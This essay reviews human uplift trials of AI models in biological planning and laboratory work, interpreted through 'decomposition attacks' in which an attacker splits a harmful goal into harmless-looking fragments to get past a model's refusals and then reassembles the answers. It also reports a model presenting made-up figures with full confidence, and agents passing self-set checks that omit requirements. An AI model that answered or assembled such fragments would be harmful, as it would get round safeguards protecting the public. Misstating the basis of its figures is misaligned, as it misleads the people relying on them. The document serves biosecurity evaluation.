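Most participants in these trials have an easier job than someone carrying out a decomposition attack. They can ask as many questions as they like, and the model is often unrestricted, so they can tell it the whole goal and have it plan the work and check the draft. The attacker has to hide the whole goal from the strong model, use that model only to answer fragments, and do everything else alone or with a weak model.

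If a trial finds that an unrestricted model doesn't help people write better plans, that is also evidence that decomposition wouldn't help them, because the same model's answers to scattered fragments are unlikely to be more useful than its help with the whole task. But the trial has to be large enough to detect a useful benefit, and the conclusion applies only to similar people and to models no stronger than the one tested. The participants must also have used the model well. An automated program that splits up tasks systematically might get more from a restricted model than an inexperienced person gets from an unrestricted one.

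We learn less about decomposition from a positive result, because it doesn't show how the model helped. The model may have supplied facts, which an attacker could also get from fragments, or it may have identified a conflict between two parts of the plan, which it could do only because it had both.

Researchers could separate these effects by adding a group that has a weak model and a strong model that refuses the parent task. Suppose 20% of the greenhouse designs have no critical failures when participants use the web and a weak model, 30% when they can also ask a strong model about fragments of the task, and 60% when the strong model is unrestricted. Fragments would then account for 10 of the 40 percentage points of uplift, and the other 30 would depend on letting the strong model work on the whole design. None of the trials described below limited a group to fragments, so they can't provide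 that breakdown.

### The first trials, in 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which twelve teams of three planned a hypothetical biological attack. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts found no significant difference in viability between plans written with and without a model. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and the plans written with AI had major flaws.

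The teams complained that the models refused requests, gave inaccurate information or were too vague. One team thought its model just saved time. The models had their usual safeguards, so the result may partly reflect refusals and can't be used to predict how the teams would have done with unrestricted versions. With twelve teams split between three conditions, there were only about four in each, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their results were sensitive to who was on each team.

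OpenAI ran a larger trial with GPT-4, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It randomly gave half of 50 biologists with PhDs and half of 50 biology students access to the model. The biologists with access used a research version that was more willing to answer risky questions. On a ten-point scale, they scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than the biologists without access. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant.

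GPT-4 may still have had an effect. If scores within each group typically varied by about two points, a comparison of 25 people with 25 others would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so a real improvement of nearly a point could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The biologists gained more than the students, as expected if people need some expertise to use the answers, but the trial was also too small to establish that difference.

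Both trials suggest that the models of 2023 gave planners little help, so fragments of their answers probably gave little help too. The same inference doesn't apply to current models, because they are far more capable.

### Planning with an unrestricted Claude

In 2025 Anthropic ran trials in which participants supplied by two contractors drafted a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people, who were given up to two days, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

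Anthropic found that participants who used the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and had substantially fewer critical failures. However, The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company as concluding that both models still made critical errors "that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

These trials found a much larger benefit than those of 2024, probably in part because the models were better. But the task and the participants had also changed, and unlike RAND's teams, nobody had to get past refusals. The groups were also small. In a group of nine, one person scoring 90% instead of 30% would raise the average by nearly 7 points. The trials are good evidence that unrestricted models had begun to improve people's plans, but they don't show how much of the improvement would have remained if Claude had answered only harmless-looking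 fragments.

### Critical failures in laboratory protocols

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners, describes a more technical trial. Biologists with PhDs but no experience of weapons or defence work had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Scientists had already published the procedure, so the task didn't require a discovery. The rubric had 96 points and 18 possible critical failures, any of which would have made the procedure fail.

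The table gives the average number of critical failures:

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet, earning about 64% of the points compared with 37%. But none of them produced a complete protocol. Their best protocol had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable.

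A protocol is useful as written only if it has no critical failures, and average failure counts can make protocols seem closer to that standard than they are. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, about 0.03% of protocols would have none when the average was 6.6, about 0.7% when it was 4.3, and about 15% when it was 1.8. So a model could remove a third of the errors while nearly every protocol still failed, and a further improvement of similar size could then make protocols with no critical failures fairly common. Real errors are probably not independent, because a strong biologist will avoid many of them at once, but the same pattern would hold to some extent.

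The differences between models are less reliable than the difference between Mythos Preview and the internet. Biologists with Opus 4.5 had fewer critical failures than those with Opus 4.6, the newer model. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three, which may explain the result. With ten people in each group, it could also be due to chance. Refusals may also have held back the Opus 4.6 group, since Anthropic describes only the Mythos Preview version as having its safeguards removed.

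The agent worked without a biologist, and all five of its protocols scored at or above the median for the biologists who had the same model. This suggests that Mythos Preview did much of the work of planning the protocol and joining its parts, and that the biologists added little. Someone who could only ask about fragments would lose that help, since the strong model would never work on the whole protocol.

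### Judging whether a plan is workable

Anthropic also asked ten biologists to write a plan for a catastrophic biological attack, again with 16 hours and Mythos Preview. Outside experts judged no plan to be both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed, and found technical gaps even in the best ones. They considered the results consistent with those from earlier models. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the results don't show how much the model improved the plans.

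Sometimes a participant proposed an idea that couldn't work, and the model developed it in detail without challenging it. By contrast, specialists who tested the model in a separate exercise consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic concluded that the model strengthened abilities that people already had.

This weakness would probably be worse in a decomposition attack. In the trial, the model had the participant's whole idea and could have pointed out that it was unworkable. A strong model that receives only fragments can't do this, so it might answer every fragment correctly and still leave the attacker with a detailed version of an unworkable plan.

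By June 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos 5 with teams that each had a biologist, someone with operational expertise and a skilled user of language models. The five teams reported that the model gave moderate to high uplift on most steps, but close examination found critical gaps in every plan. In a chemical trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. Their plans were plausible on paper, but they depended on untested physical effects and had problems of scale that the model couldn't solve.

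Chemistry testers noticed that the model presented its figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up. They could tell which only by recalculating the figures. The model also gave different estimates of the same quantity in different sessions. An assembler who asked each question in a separate conversation could easily receive two conflicting figures and be unable to tell from the wording which was right.

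### When specialists and generalists have the same model

Anthropic tested whether AI could replace specialised knowledge on a beneficial task, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three specialists in plant diseases and three generalists, each worked with an expert in language models. Each pair had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

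Anthropic suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with that, but if both kinds of pair were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The trial also had no group without the model, so it doesn't show that the specialists would have won without it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a similar exercise with two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs. The specialists scored slightly higher this time, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. The specialists did notice that several of the proposed changes to the plant affected connected biological processes, creating a trade-off the model hadn't mentioned. Separate answers would be even more likely to leave out this kind of interaction between parts, which resembles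 the effect of the greenhouse vents on watering.

The two exercises support the accumulation view more than the weapons-related trials do, because generalists wrote plans about as good as the specialists'. But unlike a novice with a set of fragments, the generalists were biologists with PhDs, each worked with an expert in using AI, and they could discuss the whole task with the model.

When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on weapons-related tasks, it observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. Graders rated the plans from a group of the company's science fellows only marginally feasible, and the fellows said they needed their own expertise to ask questions that drew out useful information. This supports the claim that recombination is a bottleneck at both the planning and joining stages, although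 Anthropic doesn't give enough figures to show how large the effect was.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* concludes that Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, could give a malicious person capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. This is consistent with the trials, because a model can provide new capabilities and still leave gaps in the final plan. But the trials compared Mythos 5 with nothing stronger than the internet, so they don't rule out that another model could have provided the same help.

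### Novices with several models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested people with much less training. Ten participants without scientific degrees, including graduates in English and film, answered written questions for two months, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program did longer computer-based tasks. Each typically did one task, with or without AI. Participants with AI could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

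Across eight sets of questions and tasks, AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong:

odds = *p*/(1 − *p*)

At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, so accuracy rose about three and a half times. The same odds ratio produces a smaller relative increase when the starting accuracy is higher. It would raise an accuracy of 50% to 81%, an increase of about 1.6 times.

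The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 2.63 to 6.87. Starting from 5%, this corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27%, so the novices almost certainly gained something. The results for individual tests varied a lot:

| Test | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Solving practical problems in virology | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A programming task about DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
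| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On the first two tests, the novices with AI also scored higher than experts who had only the internet, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had up to an hour and a half.

The long design task is the closest to recombination, because participants had to work through six connected parts in order. It is also the only one of the eight tests on which AI gave no benefit. The difference in the table was not statistically significant. The researchers think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, the models mainly helped novices find information and helped less with applying it. An attacker could get help finding information from fragments, but that help would be worth little to someone who already had a good published source.

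The result has other possible explanations. Only about 15 people did the long task, and when the researchers tested four models on it without human participants, two refused most or all requests. Refusals may have hindered the novices too. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, but they dropped the marks for it in both groups, so this mostly affects comparisons with models working alone. The result is a reason to doubt that gains on short questions carry over to long tasks, but it isn't strong evidence that they don't.

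### Why models alone often did better

On several tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who had access to models. It scored 49% to the novices' 25% on laboratory techniques, and 61% to their 42% on a broader set of biology research questions. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model 21%. But some participants had found questions from that exam online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

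About 83% of the participants with AI tried to verify its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. The researchers suggest that participants may have relied on the models too little, which would partly explain the gap. But participants also missed wrong answers when checking. Answers they were completely certain of were right only about 45% of the time. An assembler with such unreliable confidence can't remove many of the errors from a set of fragments before joining them.

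The scores of strong models working alone don't measure how well a decomposition attack would work, because in an attack a person or a weak model has to combine the answers.

The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. The models at the time evidently answered most of the questions, which fits other studies' findings that models usually answer the separate parts of a split-up request. But the figure is a rough estimate, because it comes from software that classified participants' written comments, and the same software recorded refusals by AI models for 22% of participants in the condition without AI.

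### What an expert's mark can predict

An expert's score predicts failure better than success. A protocol with a critical failure won't work if someone follows it exactly, but a protocol without one may still fail because the person following it needs skill, equipment and materials that the score doesn't measure. Anthropic notes of its virology trial that even experts would find it hard to carry out a protocol with a perfect score. Trials in which novices do the laboratory work can directly test whether they can carry out a protocol.

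A critical failure doesn't always end the project, either. The trials score a plan as it stands at the deadline, but someone carrying it out could find a mistake and correct it. This is easier with software than with a slow physical project, so the number of critical failures is a better guide to the outcome of a physical project than of a software one.

Style can affect marks too. In the novice study, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. Most of the study's tests had fixed answers, so style probably didn't affect the scores much. But experts marking free-form plans might reward tidy structure or guess which participants had used a model.

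Experts can also misjudge how much a model helped. Several who tested Mythos Preview thought it was most useful in the areas where they knew least. One warned that this could be partly because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. People who lack the relevant expertise may therefore overrate uplift, and comparison with a control group is a better guide.

Researchers could use a harmless procedure to test how well the marks predict whether a protocol works. Experts would mark protocols written by participants, and skilled technicians would then follow each one exactly. If protocols with one critical failure never worked and those with none usually did, the marks would be a good guide to what a skilled person could achieve. A second group of technicians could try to repair the faulty protocols, which would show how many of the failures were really critical.

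### Trials run by the model's developer

Anthropic has published more of these trials than most companies. It hires outside graders, but it designs the trials itself, interprets them and decides which results would be alarming. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to set a high threshold for danger, although a cautious company might overstate the danger to justify its safeguards.

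Anthropic changed its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons during 2026. When it assessed Mythos Preview in April, the threshold covered a model that could "significantly help" teams with expert support to develop novel weapons. Anthropic admitted that this wording, read literally, described many existing models, and said that it would probably revise it. By September, a model had to be able to replace the scarce specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to such weapons. The new definition is clearer but harder to meet, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 didn't meet it. The company already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training to make known weapons.

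Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the higher threshold, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached its decision. The decision relied heavily on the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's biological and chemical capabilities. The reviewers recommended recruiting more experts, developing new automated tests and giving an outside organisation access to the unpublished data.

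The chemical ratings show why more experts would help. Three chemists rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and their average rating was 2. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Three ratings are too few to tell whether the third chemist was unusually strict, used the model badly or noticed errors that the other two had missed.

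## Human trials in the laboratory

Only a few trials have measured whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest so far.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Between June and August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions each. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the web, and the other 76 to use only the web. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous exchanges. Both groups had four hours of training in using language models before learning their assignment.

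Participants had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, which represents the main skills needed to make a virus from its genetic code. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as time allowed.

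The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The team lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the study ended, but before it knew which group was which. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the research nonprofit that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

| Task | With AI and the web | With the web only |
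|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the web group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The difference was not statistically significant.

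The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the web group (P = 0.059). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 6% of the time. But the researchers tested four individual tasks this way, so the chance of at least one such gap would be about one in five. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80% to 63%, and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

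After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. The result suggests that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduction of about a quarter in the chance of success and more than a doubling, although the model puts the probability that AI helped at 86%.

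### More progress but no more finishers

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only reach a step by completing the earlier ones. More people in the AI group started each task, so that group would tend to stay ahead even if AI didn't help after the start.

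The AI group probably got further than the web group but didn't produce more finishers, partly because some people stopped just short. The DNA task required two perfect products. In the AI group, 22 people made at least one product that was perfect or nearly so, but only 12 completed the task. In the web group, 18 people did so and 14 completed the task.

To complete the core sequence, the same person had to succeed at all three tasks. Fourteen people in the AI group produced the virus, but four of them completed the sequence. In the web group, nine produced the virus and five completed the sequence. The AI group's extra successes at individual tasks came mostly from people who failed at another task. If two more of the people who produced the virus with AI had also assembled the DNA, more people would have completed the sequence in the AI group than in the web group. As Active Site points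 out, one or two lucky participants can change a result based on so few successes.

AI also seemed to help most with growing cells, which more than half of the web group managed without it. As in the pottery example, help with an easier step makes little difference. If the web group had been as likely to grow cells as the AI group and nothing else had changed, about one more person in it would have finished.

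### Separate tasks, not one project

Completing the core sequence meant passing three separate tests. Nobody made a virus from start to finish. The researchers kept the biological materials for different tasks unrelated for safety. They also supplied the DNA for the virus task, so participants didn't have to use the DNA they had assembled themselves.

The gardener could pass similar tests by writing a working program for one greenhouse controller, soldering the circuit for another, and installing a third that someone else had built. None of these tests would show whether the gardener's program worked with the gardener's circuit.

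Participants in Hong and colleagues' study never integrated the steps into one workflow, which the researchers name as an important limitation. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials. They caution against concluding that a participant could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project without more expertise or resources.

The trial therefore did not test the last stage of recombination in a decomposition attack. The researchers had also done some of the planning by dividing the project into tasks and setting a pass mark for each. Participants still had to plan and combine information within each task, for example by choosing materials that suited their method, but they didn't have to notice that a choice in one task would cause trouble in another.

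In a connected project, a mistake in one task could ruin the next, so fewer novices would probably finish in the same 156 hours. But an attacker could take longer, and could study between sessions, which the trial's rules prohibited. We also can't tell how much AI would help an attacker join the tasks, even if the attacker described the whole project to it.

### What the trial could have missed

Based on pilot simulations, the researchers had expected far more people to complete the core sequence: 18.8% of the web group and 40.4% of the AI group. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large.

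Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey's forecasts were 12% with the web alone and 27% with AI.

With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. The result is therefore evidence against the large effect that many experts expected, but not against a moderate one.

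The trial can't rule out that unrestricted help doubled the completion rate, so it also can't rule out a useful gain from the fragments obtained in a decomposition attack.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes in a commentary for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Righetti adds that the result might understate what the models could do, because participants may have been slow to learn to use them well and other developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

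The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn the technique from a mentor, but more than half of the web group succeeded without one. This supports the view that novices can learn some practical skills from written advice, videos and repeated attempts. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, so video demonstrations may teach some skills better than chatbots do.

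### Wrong advice that novices didn't catch

Before assembling the DNA by hand, participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces belonged together and how to join them, which they could do on a computer. Models often got this wrong. The AI group requested materials sooner than the web group but was no faster to request the right ones.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to ask a useful follow-up question. However, participants could send the DNA they had made for analysis and get the results within a day. The results could show that they had made the wrong thing, but they still had to find out why. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the web group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

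Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that the original analysis had made the puzzle look easier than it was. That analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of the others had failed at the practical work.

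But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose choices could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56.

This is some of the most direct evidence for the recombination bottleneck. Participants had gathered the necessary pieces but didn't know which ones to use. Nearly all of them would have looked successful if they had been judged only on whether they obtained the right pieces. A decomposition attack can look successful in the same way when the model answers each separate question but no one has yet assembled the answers.

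It is also evidence that the bottleneck could shrink. If all 60 people had made a workable choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the web group who did. The estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Of the 29 who made a workable choice, 17 still failed, so correct advice would not have been enough for everyone.

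Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. They had expected models to solve the puzzle if participants supplied enough context. An attacker asking about fragments would often have to leave that context out, so improvements in models may help such an attacker less than they help someone with unrestricted access.

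### The UK government's findings

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports more positive results for novices using AI. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with AI as for people with only the web (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7 figure is an odds ratio, so people with AI were less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. For example, if 10% of the web group wrote feasible protocols, 34% of the AI group would have. AISI doesn't give the success rates, so we can't tell how much AI raised them.

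The finding is compatible with Hong's because it concerns writing a protocol, not carrying it out. AISI has also begun to connect the two. It rates AI-written protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing, and has tested selected protocols in a laboratory to see whether the ratings were reliable.

AISI also reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It is unclear whether this contradicts Hong's trial, as it appears to, because AISI does not give the number of participants, the tasks, the success rates or any results for a comparison group. Five people in Hong's web group completed all three core tasks without AI, so novices' success with AI does not by itself establish uplift.

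The link between model use and success is also hard to interpret, because more determined participants may ask more questions and also work harder in other ways. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at growing cells, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

AISI's tests of models working alone help explain why novices may not get the good advice that models can give. By mid-2025, models outperformed experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from photographs, but 40% of Hong's AI group never uploaded an image. However, uploading more images didn't predict success at growing cells, so we can't assume that uploading images would have helped those people.

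Models also had trouble joining the pieces. In AISI's tests, they could find the DNA sequences needed for a design but struggled to complete it, sometimes because they put the sequences in the wrong order. Many of Hong's participants were therefore relying on models for a step that models at the time often got wrong.

### A pilot study at Los Alamos

A smaller trial is closer to recombination in one way, because each stage depended on the one before. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over about three days, the participants had to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the web, and five had only the web.

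Three people in the AI group and one in the web group passed every stage on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then confirmed that three of the four in the AI group and two of the three in the web group had produced the protein.

These numbers are too small to establish uplift. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still get at least three of the four first-attempt successes by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could have done without that help. The researchers present the study as a pilot and recommend that future trials focus on how AI changes people's work as well as whether they succeed.

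In earlier sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. This confused the volunteers, but they could tell that something was wrong, whereas a novice can't tell a wrong choice of DNA from a right one. Using o1 seemed to solve the red-button problem, but some participants said its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work.

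The table compares the available evidence:

| Study | Participants and comparison | What they did | Main result | Published detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, AI and web or web only | Five separate laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the core sequence | Full methods, results by task and step, and analysis code |
| AISI, protocol study | People without a scientific background, AI or web only | Wrote a protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | Odds ratio and interval, but no success rates or group sizes |
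| AISI, laboratory studies | Novices with AI | Hard laboratory tasks | Some succeeded, more often if they used the model more | No group sizes, success rates or comparison results |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices, AI and web or web only | One connected three-day procedure | Three with AI and two without made the protein | Results for every participant |

AISI withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. That is a good reason not to publish the tasks, but it could publish group sizes and success rates without revealing how anyone did the work. Until it does, Hong's trial deserves more weight than AISI's tests as evidence of whether AI helps novices finish laboratory work.

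### Why there are few results for newer models

All of these trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much more capable. Laboratory trials take too long to keep up with new models. According to METR, Hong's trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. Four leading models came out during the eight weeks that participants were in the laboratory. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from companies' release schedules, and checking how well quicker tests predict their results.

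AI companies are starting to run their own laboratory trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the company's trials as at an early stage. Before releasing Beam, Reflection had novices write plans with either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, rather than work in a laboratory. One person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score, so the comparison depends heavily on who happened to be in each group. Reflection acknowledges that the trial didn't measure practical skill or whether the plans would work.

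Hong's web group will remain a useful baseline as the models change. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how often novices would succeed without AI. Researchers who repeat the tasks with newer models can better judge whether a gain of, say, 15 percentage points is large.

### Attackers with some training

Trials of novices may also test the wrong people, since a more likely attacker may be someone with a biology degree who lacks one or two techniques. Such a person can ask precise questions, notice when an answer makes no sense, and foresee how one stage will affect the next. A planner and an assembler need these abilities, which Hong's participants often seemed to lack. A trial in which novices fail to use a model's answers therefore gives little reassurance about people who have these abilities.

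People with some training would probably also benefit from better models sooner than novices would. If safety decisions wait until novices show a clear gain, specialists may already have been getting useful help for some time. Past attacks give this concern some support. Aum Shinrikyo's members included trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that an army biodefence researcher was responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

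The main reply is that novices far outnumber specialists. If there were 1,000 novices for every specialist who wanted to build a weapon, raising each novice's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points would add as many successes as raising each specialist's chance from zero to 100%. But most novices might give up early, and a specialist might do more damage.

There is little direct evidence about partly trained people in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues checked whether AI helped participants with more biology experience more than others, and found no clear difference. The test was weak because they had excluded anyone with much experience, and participants averaged about 5 out of 30 on a survey of laboratory experience. Participants who did better on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells, which suggests that general ability mattered among these novices.

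The planning trials provide some indirect evidence. The biologists who wrote virology protocols with Claude Mythos Preview did better than those who had only the web. Their protocols still contained critical failures, some of which they might have corrected in the laboratory.

Surveys of working scientists also suggest that AI helps less in the laboratory than in other research work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it with laboratory work. However, someone missing one technique could gain much more from AI in the laboratory than these professionals, who may gain little because they already have the necessary skills and colleagues.

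Righetti expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and dangerous subjects need stricter oversight. Experts also differ so much that two randomly chosen groups might not be comparable unless they were large.

Researchers could reduce that last problem by comparing each person with themselves. Each participant would do two harmless projects of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, and half would start with AI. Skills learned in one project might carry over to the next, so the projects would need to use different techniques. To test recombination, each stage of a project would have to use what the participants themselves made in the stage before.

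## How agents and stronger models change the attacker's task

Many novices in the laboratory trials gathered the right pieces but chose among them or combined them badly. An agent can now do much of the choosing and combining. Its scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop, carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. The scaffold also keeps records that let the agent return to a decision from hours earlier.

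### What a scaffold can take over

The table shows how an agent could do the planner's and assembler's work on the greenhouse controller, and where it could still go wrong:

| Job | What the agent does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the parts | Writes down everything the controller needs and updates the list as answers arrive | The list leaves out the gap between the heater's thresholds |
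| Tracking dependencies | Records which parts share the 3.3-volt supply and rechecks them if the supply changes | Nobody recorded that the vents affect the watering |
| Running tests | Simulates a winter after every change | The fault appears only in a real, damp greenhouse |
| Finding mismatches | Compares the units and formats in different answers | Two answers look compatible but share a wrong assumption |
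| Retrying | Asks again for the one part that failed | The model repeats its mistake |

AISI compared leading models in a basic scaffold with agents that used the best scaffolds from outside developers. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate on a set of ordinary software tasks by almost 40%. The gap later narrowed, perhaps because newer models do more of the planning themselves or because the tasks had become too easy to show a difference.

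A scaffold can also stop an agent from declaring success too early. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent reproduce the results of four papers. The agent turned each claim in a paper into a target and recorded evidence for it. The system accepted the work only if the files contained that evidence. According to *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary of the study, all twelve runs passed and the agent matched all 158 targets.

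But the agent divided the same paper into different targets on repeated runs. A perfect score therefore means that the agent finished its own list of targets, which may not include everything the task required. If an agent leaves the heater's thresholds off its list, it will have no test for them, and the controller will pass.

People still have to check some of the work that agents do. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by OpenAI and academic partners, describes how agents updated and sped up old research software. Much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying the results, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*. A novice who uses an agent to combine split-up answers may still have to verify the result, which is the part of the job that most needs an expert.

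### The assembler has to know the purpose

In a decomposition attack, a strong model may answer each fragment because the fragment leaves out the purpose, but the agent assembling the answers has to know what the finished result must do. Otherwise it can't notice that something is missing or choose between conflicting answers. A safety-trained model given the parent task along with the answers may refuse to combine them, just as it would refuse the parent task. The attacker then has to use a weak model, an unrestricted one or a person. If the recombination bottleneck is real, this means giving the hardest work to the less capable model.

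How much this matters depends on the task. Someone can make the heater and vent programs use the same units without knowing what the controller is for, but to judge whether the whole controller will keep seedlings alive, they need to know that is its purpose.

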